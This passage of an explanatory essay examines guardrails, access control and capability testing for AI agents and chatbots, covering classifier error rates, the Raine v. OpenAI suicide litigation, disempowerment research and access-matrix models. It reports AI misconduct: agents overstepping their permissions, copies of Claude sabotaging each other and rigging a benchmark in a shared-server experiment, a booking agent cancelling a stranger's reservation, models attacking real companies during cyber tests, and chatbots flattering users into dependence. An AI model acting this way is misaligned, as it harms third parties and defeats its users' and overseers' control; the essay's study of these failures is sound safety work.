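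Qu and colleagues found some support for this. OpenHands, the one agent in their study that asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three. It also completed slightly more of the tasks, so asking didn't obviously make it less useful. The agents differ in other ways, though, and the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

Another test used 76 pairs of scenarios in which one version of the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch and the other didn't. With one underlying model, removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1%. In a larger set that varied several other features at random, the effect was only 2.6 percentage points. Clear instructions probably help, but it's hard to say how much.

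People also stop reading questions if they get too many. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. The company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was comparing the testers with its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers might also have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects. Users seem to pay more attention to plans, since they reject 39% of the ones Claude Code shows them. An agent that asks once about a plan may therefore get a more useful answer than one that asks about every command.

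Asking the user questions doesn't help if they won't give the missing information or don't have it. A click-farm operator would say that the clicks are for testing, just as a tester would. The warehouse manager would honestly confirm that the company wants extra bolts, but wouldn't know what the other forty-nine companies are ordering.

### Checking actions and outputs

If the input reveals too little, a guardrail could instead examine what the agent proposes to do. This is a strong response to the AutoElicit cases, because a command that deletes every file in a project is much less ambiguous than the request "Clean up the project".

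*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones et al., 2026) presents a guardrail of this kind called DeAction. Before each action, a language model quickly checks it and lets it through if it is obviously appropriate. Otherwise, the model analyses what the action would do and whether that serves the user's request. If the action fails this check, the agent receives an explanation and can propose another. On 2,264 actions that people had labelled, the best version caught 76.8% of the misaligned ones, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were misaligned, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7%.

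More than half of the misaligned actions came from agents following an attacker's instructions, so the overall figure doesn't show how well DeAction handles harm without an attacker. To get enough examples of accidental harm, Ning and colleagues also had an agent carry out a separate harmful subtask and spliced the result into an ordinary run. These spliced actions may be easier to spot than a real misunderstanding.

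Anthropic has figures from actual use of its check on Claude Code's actions, which combines a fast filter that leans towards blocking with a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the review cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, the same trade-off that a threshold creates. The sample of overeager actions was small, with only 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for changes to a proposed piece of code but hasn't clearly agreed to overwrite its history.

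The likelihood argument also applies to actions. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the agent could act on authorised targets or on very similar unauthorised ones. The system blocked 19.0% of the unauthorised actions and 19.8% of the authorised ones, which is no better than chance. Some actions, such as edits inside the project folder, never reach the classifier, but the rates were still 29.7% and 31.9% among those the test counted as subject to it. These results came from deliberately confusing cases and an early version of the system, so they don't contradict the much better results on obviously dangerous commands. The check works when the action itself looks wrong, but does poorly when the only difference is what the user would have permitted.

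Output guardrails, which examine text before the agent sends it, have the same limit. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that these guardrails can miss harm from a sequence of harmless-looking actions. A click on an advert looks the same whoever asked for it, and an order for 2,200 boxes of bolts looks like any other order.

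### Giving the guardrail the whole trajectory

The most ambitious reply is to give the guardrail the agent's whole trajectory so far, including any earlier conversation with the user. In theory this can't make the best possible test worse, because a test that receives the full trajectory can always ignore everything except the input. It would also help with the deleted project, where the warning sign was a cleanup request combined with a project that had no history.

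In practice, classifiers don't always make good use of extra information. Anthropic's check got worse at catching overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. The company suspects that a longer record is harder to read and that the agent's explanations can make a bad action sound reasonable. It settled on giving the check only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Without the user's messages, the check missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Ning and colleagues also avoid the raw record, which is mostly screenshots and low-level mouse and keyboard actions, and instead give DeAction a short written summary of each earlier step.

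Models can also fail to act on evidence they have seen. Ding and colleagues found that when Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Opus refused a task, they almost always refused at the first step, even though later screens often revealed more. In tasks that involved forwarding abusive messages, Opus read the abuse and then sent it on as asked. MirrorGuard, a separate guardrail that checks the screen and the agent's reasoning at every step, was better at catching problems partway through. On 50 difficult tasks, some of which included hostile web pages, it cut the share that ended in harm from 100% to 24% for one agent and from 96% to 70% for another. But it refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, which is far too many for most offices.

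Classifiers will probably get better at reading long records, so their current difficulty with them is a weak reason to give up on trajectories. The lasting limit is that a trajectory covers only one agent and one task. If a click farm starts a new session for every click, each of its trajectories contains a request, a page and a click, just as the tester's does. In the week of the bolt shortage, each wholesaler's trajectory would contain an accurate report, a correct stock count and an order under the limit, much as it would when suppliers had plenty of bolts.

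## Harm that builds up over a conversation

Someone who confides in a chatbot for months usually does so from one account, whereas a click farm can start a new session for every click. The company running the chatbot may therefore have the history that a check on single messages lacks, but it still needs a rule for when that history should change the chatbot's response.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old in California who started using OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the lawsuit, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for the probability that it involved self-harm or other harmful content.

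According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory, which keeps facts about a user between conversations, had recorded his age and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, even though OpenAI could have done so and already blocked some requests for copyrighted text.

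If these figures are right, this wasn't emergent harm as defined earlier, because a message that scores above 90% is a trigger by itself and, the parents allege, some of ChatGPT's replies were plainly dangerous. The case is still relevant here because the warnings kept increasing and, according to the parents, no rule required a stronger response as they accumulated. Edelson PC also alleges that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. A check that considered the image together with the earlier conversations would have had much more evidence.

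In its November 2025 answer to the family's complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also cited his statements to ChatGPT that he had shown signs of risk for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the family's lawyer called the response "disturbing". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that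 the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without enough context.

Both sides' numbers could be correct. ChatGPT may have suggested getting help more than 100 times while the moderation software flagged 377 messages. In that case, the hundredth flag may have led to much the same response as the first. We still wouldn't know whether a stronger response would have saved him.

In early 2026, the court had not yet resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge had by then coordinated 13 cases, including Raine, to deal with their shared evidence and legal questions. There are now 33 cases, according to The San Francisco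 Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the families were still pursuing them in December 2026.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege, among other things, that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. That kind of harm would be hard to find in any single reply.

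### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines first sued. In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules. OpenAI also said that, separately, the classifier that blocks content sometimes underestimates how serious that content is.

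Tests of single prompts can miss this weakness. Edelson PC cites OpenAI's published results for GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. On requests for self-harm instructions, the model scored 100% in a test with one question and one answer, and 73.5% in a test with several rounds of conversation. Length may not explain the whole drop, since the longer test may also have used harder questions.

A longer conversation is more likely to include an unsafe reply even if the model doesn't get worse as it goes on. Suppose each reply in a difficult conversation has a 99% chance of being safe, and that failures are independent. The chance that the first 100 replies are all safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 63%. Real failures probably cluster, which would change the figure, but someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day gives it many more chances to fail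 than someone who asks one question.

OpenAI has since reported large improvements. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that responses fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often across several areas of mental health. OpenAI also put the updated model's reliability in longer, harder conversations at over 95%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

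### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Moderation software can recognise many messages about suicide, but it has much less to detect when a user gradually comes to rely on a chatbot's judgment instead of their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

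They rated conversations for the potential to cause each of these:

- **Reality distortion** could happen when a user describes an elaborate plot against them and Claude confirms it.
- **Value judgment distortion** could happen when a user lets Claude decide whether a partner is "toxic" and what to do about the relationship.
- **Action distortion** could happen when a user asks Claude to write every message to someone they are dating and appears to send each one unchanged.

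The third kind is often the closest to emergent harm. Most people would say that helping someone with one or two awkward text messages is harmless. But Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude wrote romantic messages for 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with instructions on when to send them, while the user kept returning for the next one. In many of these conversations, a guardrail that checked each request separately would have little reason to block any of them, although some conversations also included manipulative tactics that it might catch.

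The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that analyses conversations without showing them to staff. It rates the conversations automatically, groups similar ones and gives the researchers a summary of each group. Privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts, so the researchers couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, which is still roughly 770 per million. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

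Sharma and colleagues also measured amplifying factors, which aren't disempowering by themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. One is the user's vulnerability, which was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. Another is the user treating Claude as an authority, for example by asking its permission for everyday decisions. More serious amplifying factors mostly came with more disempowerment, so they might be useful warning signs, though the study doesn't show that they cause it.

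Most of these figures measure potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards. But in some transcripts, users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and in others, users regretted sending messages Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Users often liked these conversations at the time. Among conversations they chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Developers often use people's preferences to train models, so if users reward a chatbot for making their decisions, training may teach it to do so more often, and measured user satisfaction would improve. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the more disempowering answer.

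In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be a change in Claude, in its users or in who leaves a rating, and the researchers don't claim to know which.

Users gave a more positive account in a 2026 ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They consistently said that using AI over time had given them more control over their lives, and these perceived gains often mattered more to them than worries about accuracy. The ethnographers caution that feeling more capable may not mean having lasting ability or real power.

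The two studies don't contradict each other. Most users could benefit while a small number are harmed, and a study of 51 people could easily include nobody who was harmed. Users' own reports can't establish whether they were harmed either, since someone who had come to believe a false theory might also report feeling more in control. But the people in the ethnographic study knew things about their lives that no transcript contains. For example, a user who asks Claude to write a difficult email may have spent a week deciding what it should say.

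### What a guardrail with memory would count

The simplest accumulation rule keeps a running total of warnings for each user. Suppose that every day a guardrail multiplies yesterday's total by 0.9, so that old warnings fade, and adds the scores of the day's flagged messages. If *S*ₜ is the total on day *t* and *x*ₜ is the sum of that day's scores, then:

*S*ₜ = 0.9 × *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ

If a user's scores add up to the same amount each day, their total settles at ten times that amount. If every flagged message scores 0.5, a user who averages 2.5 flagged messages a week adds about 0.18 a day, and their total settles near 1.8. A user who averages 20 a week adds about 1.4 a day, and their total settles near 14. A limit of 8 would separate these two users, even though their flagged messages all have the same score.

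Those rates are close to the ones alleged in Raine for December and April. Such a rule could therefore have triggered a stronger response between those months, but a good limit is easy to choose in hindsight. A novelist writing about suicide or a volunteer preparing training material for a crisis line could also reach 14. Such users may greatly outnumber people in danger, so even a fairly accurate rule could mostly flag people who aren't in danger.

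Comparing users with their own past would help with the novelist, whose total might be high every month, but it would miss someone who was already in crisis when they opened the account. Because the total fades, the user with a total of 14 would fall below the limit six days after they stopped writing, and their silence could mean that they were better or much worse. The guardrail would also need a separate rule for single messages that need an immediate response, because one message scoring 0.95 would barely move the total.

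It also helps to count the chatbot's own replies. If it has suggested a crisis line 20 times and the user keeps returning in distress, the suggestion probably isn't enough. For action distortion, a guardrail could count how many messages in a row the chatbot has written for the user. The count wouldn't show whether the user minded, but when it is high, the chatbot could ask what they want to say before writing another.

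OpenAI has given ChatGPT a kind of memory for this purpose, which keeps notes instead of a count. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT may then answer a later request more carefully, even if the request looks ordinary by itself. Notes preserve more meaning than a count does, and could in principle record that a user is writing a novel.

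In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, its recent updates improved the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the improvements on the default model were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also used conversations designed to imitate dangerous situations, so they can't measure how many people the updates have helped.

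The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious with someone for as long as OpenAI keeps it. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats, which suggests unneeded caution doesn't happen often enough to bother most people.

### When counting becomes surveillance or paternalism

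Few people would call it surveillance when a chatbot gives a gentler answer because of something a user wrote last week. The word fits better when a stranger reads the conversation or someone else learns about it. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its trained staff already review flagged accounts, including relevant behaviour over time, and that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people.

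A company should require more evidence before it takes stronger action. OpenAI shows reminders to take a break during long sessions, and an unnecessary reminder wastes a few seconds of the user's time. A mistaken police visit could be frightening or dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. For privacy reasons, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police as of August 2025.

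OpenAI has since added an intermediate step for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. A user can choose one person for OpenAI to alert if there is a serious concern about self-harm. ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may alert this person and encourages the user to contact them directly. Staff then review the case before any alert goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, according to IT Brief New Zealand. This avoids much of the objection to surveillance because the user agreed beforehand and chose who would know. It doesn't help people who never turn it on, who may include some of the most isolated users. For teenagers with linked accounts, OpenAI may notify the parents about signs of acute distress, but doesn't let them read the conversations.

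Other families want companies to intervene more. Relatives of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI for not reporting the shooter. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that OpenAI had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning". In a case about a different shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that keeps a running total for every user may find that argument harder to make, which could give companies a reason to track users less.

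Paternalism is a bigger worry with disempowerment than with suicide. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone else isn't necessarily a problem, and that users' ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. An adult who hates writing may be happy for Claude to write all their messages. A guardrail would need many months of information about the user's relationships and beliefs to assess whether those messages fit the user's values. Collecting it is far more intrusive than counting messages about self-harm, and the harm it could prevent is usually less severe. A sensible rule for adults would probably go no further than asking the user a question or suggesting a break.

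Even a very intrusive guardrail could miss someone who uses several accounts, as the click farm did, or who talks to two companies' chatbots about the same problem.

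## Access control and permitted actions that do harm together

An access control check only has to establish who is making a request and whether they are allowed to make it. It doesn't have to judge whether a message is dangerous or a user is in distress, so it is more predictable than a guardrail. If a company's rules are correct and its software applies them to every request, a forbidden action won't go through, however harmless the request looks.

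### The access matrix

Computer scientists describe such rules with a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, which is a user or a program acting for one, and each column stands for an object, such as a file, a database or a tool. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over that object. For the building-supplies wholesaler, part of the matrix might look like this:

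| Subject | Stock database | Supplier price lists | Ordering tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse manager | read, change | read | order, approve |
| Purchasing agent | read | read | order up to $10,000 |
| Customer-service agent | read | none | none |

When the purchasing agent tries to order bolts, the check looks up the cell for that agent and the ordering tool and applies the limit written there. If the agent tried to change the stock count, the check would find only read permission and block the change.

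Under the principle of least privilege, each subject gets only the rights its job requires. The customer-service agent has to tell callers what is in stock, so it can read the database, but it doesn't need to see suppliers' prices. Even if an attacker takes over the agent, or the agent makes a mistake, it can't reveal those prices or order anything.

A correct policy, enforced on every request, guarantees only that each action was authorised individually. Suppose the wholesaler's warehouse has two loading bays. A maintenance agent may close the north bay for repairs, and a cleaning agent may close the south bay for cleaning. Either closure alone is harmless, but if both agents choose Tuesday morning, no lorry can unload. The company could prevent this by taking away one agent's right to close its bay, but that would also block that agent's harmless closures. If both agents keep their rights,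 a check that only looks up cells in the matrix will approve both closures for the same morning.

As long as the matrix stays the same, the check approves a sequence of any length whenever it would approve each action separately. Whether the sequence does harm can depend on the order, timing and totals of its actions, which the matrix does not include.

### Three agents and one server

Conflicts between agents that take instructions from different people are harder to foresee than the problem with the loading bays, which anyone who has run a warehouse could foresee. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), based on behaviour the company had seen in real use, shows what can happen.

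The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran an application's backend, written in Python. Each agent had access to that machine and an instruction to migrate the backend to a different language. At the start, none of them knew about the others. The researchers watched them for four hours.

With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised some of their code as another agent's.

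Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and sorted them by how the conflict ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the episode ended.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. When the Mythos models and Opus 4.8 settled a conflict, they mostly did so within two hours.

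The 98% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. In some episodes with Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. A truce also doesn't mean that the users got what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to find which programming language performed best. In one of these, the agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. Other truces ended with the agents cleaning up their sabotage and asking a person to intervene, which most companies would probably prefer.

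Most people would object to an agent disabling a colleague's account, so that part of the conflict isn't emergent harm as defined earlier. Least privilege would also help with it, since an agent that only has to replace a backend shouldn't need to manage other users' accounts. One Mythos Preview agent noted that it had root (full administrator rights) and considered using it to take away the others' access.

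Even with narrower rights, the agents would still have conflicted. Each needed the right to install a new backend, and each installation replaced someone else's. Any installation could have been good work if only one agent had been using the server. Programmers often handle competing changes with a lock, which lets only one program change an object at a time. A lock would have made these agents take turns, but the next agent could still have started translating the Rust agent's work into another language once it was finished.

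The company needed someone to choose a language. Once someone has chosen, access control can easily enforce the decision by taking the right to install away from the other two agents. But the matrix records only what each agent may do, not what it is trying to achieve, so nobody can tell from it that there is a decision to make.

We can't infer from these results how often such conflicts happen in ordinary offices, because the researchers chose goals that the agents couldn't all achieve and didn't tell the agents about one another. Most companies would probably tell the agents that three teams were working on the same server, though people sometimes forget.

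### When the permissions themselves are wrong

Two other incidents from 2026 look similar but have a simpler explanation. In one, a man in Australia used a personal AI agent to book gym classes. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. Lu and Bengio (2026) recount in *AI Safety* that he later asked whether the agent could move him up from fourth place on a waitlist. The agent discovered that the booking system would let one customer cancel another's reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved the man up to third. He hadn't told the agent to remove anyone and immediately asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

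An access matrix for the gym should give each member the right to cancel only their own reservations. The booking system let the agent use a right that its user should not have had. Lu and Bengio classify this as weak authorisation enforcement. They also blame the agent for pursuing a better place in the queue by an unacceptable method. The gym could fix its part of the problem by checking who owns a reservation before cancelling it, which would not disadvantage honest customers.

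The user could have reduced the risk too. The agent could call operations that the gym's normal booking page didn't offer, so restricting it to that page might have kept it away from the flaw. After the incident, Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to avoid giving them broad access.

Suppose instead that every member's agent reserved a place in every class as soon as booking opened, then cancelled the unwanted places an hour before each class. Members who would have taken those places might have made other plans by then, leaving the classes half empty. An ownership check would not prevent this, because each agent would have used only its own member's rights.

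The other incident took place during cybersecurity tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, Claude had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could search.

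Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target with the same name as a real company's website, and it attacked the real company. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

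In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, after further investigation, it had found a fourth incident and concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

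The models' conduct was therefore part of the problem, but Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended. The intended rule was right, but the system failed to enforce it. Breaking into a company can also be recognised as harmful without looking at anyone else's actions. In later tests, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught these behaviours.

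Engineers could fix the gym's system and the test machines without taking anything away from legitimate users. They can't do that in the migration experiment, because the agent needs the right to install a backend to do its job.

### Whether anyone can check the rules in advance

The gym's mistake was easy to describe once someone had found it. It's harder to check a system in which agents create files, start other agents and pass rights to them, because the access matrix keeps changing. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied such matrices in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

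In their model, a set of commands can change the matrix. For example, one command lets a program create a file and become its owner, and another lets the owner give someone else the right to read it. If Sam creates a file called Data and gives Joe the right to read it, the matrix gains a column for Data, with "own" in Sam's row and "read" in Joe's. Roughly speaking, the starting matrix is safe if no sequence of commands can give a particular right to someone who shouldn't get it.

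Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every possible set of commands and every starting matrix. The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system of agents is safe. The paper also gives an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though few real systems are that simple. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, mentions another model from the same year in which the time needed to check security grows in proportion to the size of the system.

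In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later reported two errors in the 1976 paper. One is in a proof about how hard the single-change case is to decide, so it doesn't affect the general result.

Checking is also possible in principle if nobody can create new subjects or objects. With three subjects, four objects and three kinds of right, the matrix has 36 yes-or-no entries. This allows 2³⁶ matrices, or about 69 billion, and a computer could search them all. A company could make its system easier to check by limiting what its agents can create and which rights they can pass on.

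For emergent harm, the more important limit is that "safe" here refers only to the spread of rights. The matrix for the two loading bays is safe in this sense because neither agent ever gains a right, so even an algorithm that could perfectly determine whether a matrix is safe would have found no problem with it.

### Quotas and separation of duties

Some forms of access control account for more than one action. A quota limits how much of something a subject can use in a given period. If a resource has capacity *C* and each of *n* subjects has a quota of *C*/*n*, their total use can't exceed *C*, even if they don't know about each other.

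Suppliers could provide 105,000 boxes of bolts to fifty wholesalers, so a quota of 2,100 boxes each would have prevented the shortage, even though each wholesaler wanted 2,200. A quota might also have protected the shared job queue that agents flooded in another of Anthropic's tests.

Setting such a quota requires knowing the total capacity and the number of buyers, but each supplier may know only its own stock. A wholesaler that reaches its limit with one supplier can go to another. It could also open five accounts and get five quotas, much as the click farm spread its clicks. Even without these problems, equal quotas would waste some of the supply, because a company that needed 2,500 boxes for a hospital would go short while another left part of its allowance unused.

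A quota is less useful when the harm doesn't come from overuse. Limiting each migration agent to installing ten backends a day would have slowed the conflict, but the agents would still have replaced each other's work.

Separation of duties requires different subjects to carry out different steps of a sensitive task. Companies have long used it against fraud. For instance, the employee who adds a supplier to the approved list may be barred from paying that supplier, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice.

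Separating duties could have worked very well in the migration experiment. If the agents could prepare new backends but only the server's owner could install them, the owner would have received proposals for three languages and could have picked one. But the company would have had to recognise beforehand that installation was the step to protect, and send all the requests to the same person. If three managers had each approved their own agent's installation, separating the duties would have changed nothing.

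The second subject also needs different information or judgment from the first. A second agent running on the same model and reading the same report about steel would probably approve an order for 2,200 boxes. Anthropic expects agents facing the same situation to act much more alike than people would. A human approver at each wholesaler might be more sceptical of the report but would still see only one company's order.

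### The Chinese Wall

History-based access control uses a record of what has already happened to decide what a subject may do next. Errico's specification does this by taking into account what data an agent has read during a session. The rule that Doshi and colleagues considered for the calendar agent also does this, by forbidding any email after the agent has listed the user's events.

A much older example comes from financial firms, whose analysts learn confidential information about the companies they advise. An analyst who knows one oil company's plans shouldn't advise its competitor. This rule is called the Chinese Wall, and in 1989 Brewer and Nash turned it into a precise model in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*.

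In the model, all the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. A second matrix, which starts out empty, records which files each subject has already accessed. A subject may open a file in either of two situations:

1. The file belongs to a company whose data the subject has already accessed.
2. The file belongs to a conflict-of-interest class from which the subject has accessed nothing.

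Brewer and Nash use an example with three companies. Bank-A is in one class, while Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B are together in another. If a new analyst makes three requests in the order below, the system responds as follows:

| Request | Already accessed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company-A | nothing | allow |
| Bank-A | Oil Company-A | allow, because banks are a different class |
| Oil Company-B | Oil Company-A, Bank-A | refuse, because the analyst has a competitor's data |

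If the analyst had opened Oil Company-B's files first, the system would have refused access to Oil Company-A's. An ordinary access matrix can't produce this result unless someone changes the analyst's rights after each choice. The rule prevents a harmful combination while leaving each part of it available to someone, and it requires no judgment about what is in the files.

Information can still get around the wall through other people. Suppose one analyst can access Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and a colleague can access Oil Company-B and Bank-A. The first analyst could copy Oil Company-A's plans into Bank-A's files, where the colleague could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that a subject can't write to one company's dataset if the subject can read another company's confidential data. This prevents the leak, but an analyst who has read two clients' files can then write to neither,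 which would make ordinary consulting difficult.

The wall itself can also make permitted choices harmful in combination. Each analyst may choose either of the two oil companies. If they all choose Oil Company-A, nobody can open Oil Company-B's files, and the firm can no longer serve that client even though every analyst followed the rules.

Brewer and Nash insist that the access history must belong to the human user, not to each program the user runs. Otherwise, an analyst could open Oil Company-A's files with one program and Oil Company-B's with another. This mistake is easier to make with AI agents, because one person can start dozens of them. If each new agent begins with an empty history, the wall does little to stop that person from reading both companies' files.

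Someone also has to define the conflict-of-interest classes in advance. That's fairly easy for oil companies, since people already know which ones compete. It was harder for the calendar agent, because someone would have had to realise that a hospital building's name could reveal a diagnosis.

A history kept for each subject would also miss the closure of the two loading bays, since each agent has closed only one. The company would have to keep a history for the warehouse instead, and refuse to close one bay while the other is shut. Similarly, it could keep a history for the server in the migration experiment and refuse to let an agent replace a backend that another agent had installed in the past week, unless the server's owner agreed. Whoever writes this rule would only need to know that agents sometimes undo each other's work, not that the experiment involved three languages. A fairly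 general rule can therefore stop some conflicts that nobody has foreseen.

A history-based rule would need a shared record of all fifty companies' orders to prevent the bolt shortage. The companies are competitors and have good reasons not to tell each other what they are buying.

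## Capability verification and combinations of safe parts

Competing wholesalers may refuse to share their orders, but each can still test its own agent before letting it buy anything. Most capability verification happens at this stage, when engineers have time to examine a component thoroughly because no supplier is waiting for an answer. The term covers two different practices.

### Dangerous models and misdescribed tools

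Companies that develop large models test them for dangerous capabilities and publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models". The tests check whether a model has crossed thresholds that Anthropic set in advance. A model crosses one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It crosses a higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, and released it with protections such as real-time classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its tests of dangerous capabilities under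 biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

A company that builds an agent on such a model also has to verify that suppliers have accurately described what the agent's tools and skills do. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that prepares an agent for one kind of task. Suppose a supplier describes a tool as looking up steel prices, but the tool also sends the company's stock figures to an unknown server. Engineers could discover this by running the tool in isolation and watching its network traffic.

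A dangerous-capability test looks for the most a model can do, whether or not anyone intended it. A tool check only compares a tool with its description, so a tool that openly declares that it deletes databases will pass. But both practices examine one component at a time, and both invite the same inference:

1. Every component has passed its tests.
2. A component that passes can't cause the harm in question by itself.
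3. The system contains only these components.
4. Therefore, the system can't cause that harm.

A company that approves tools one by one and then lets its agents use any approved tool is relying on something like this inference, though few people would state it so bluntly. Some developers don't rely on it alone. Anthropic, for example, also publishes risk reports on how its models' capabilities and its protections fit together.

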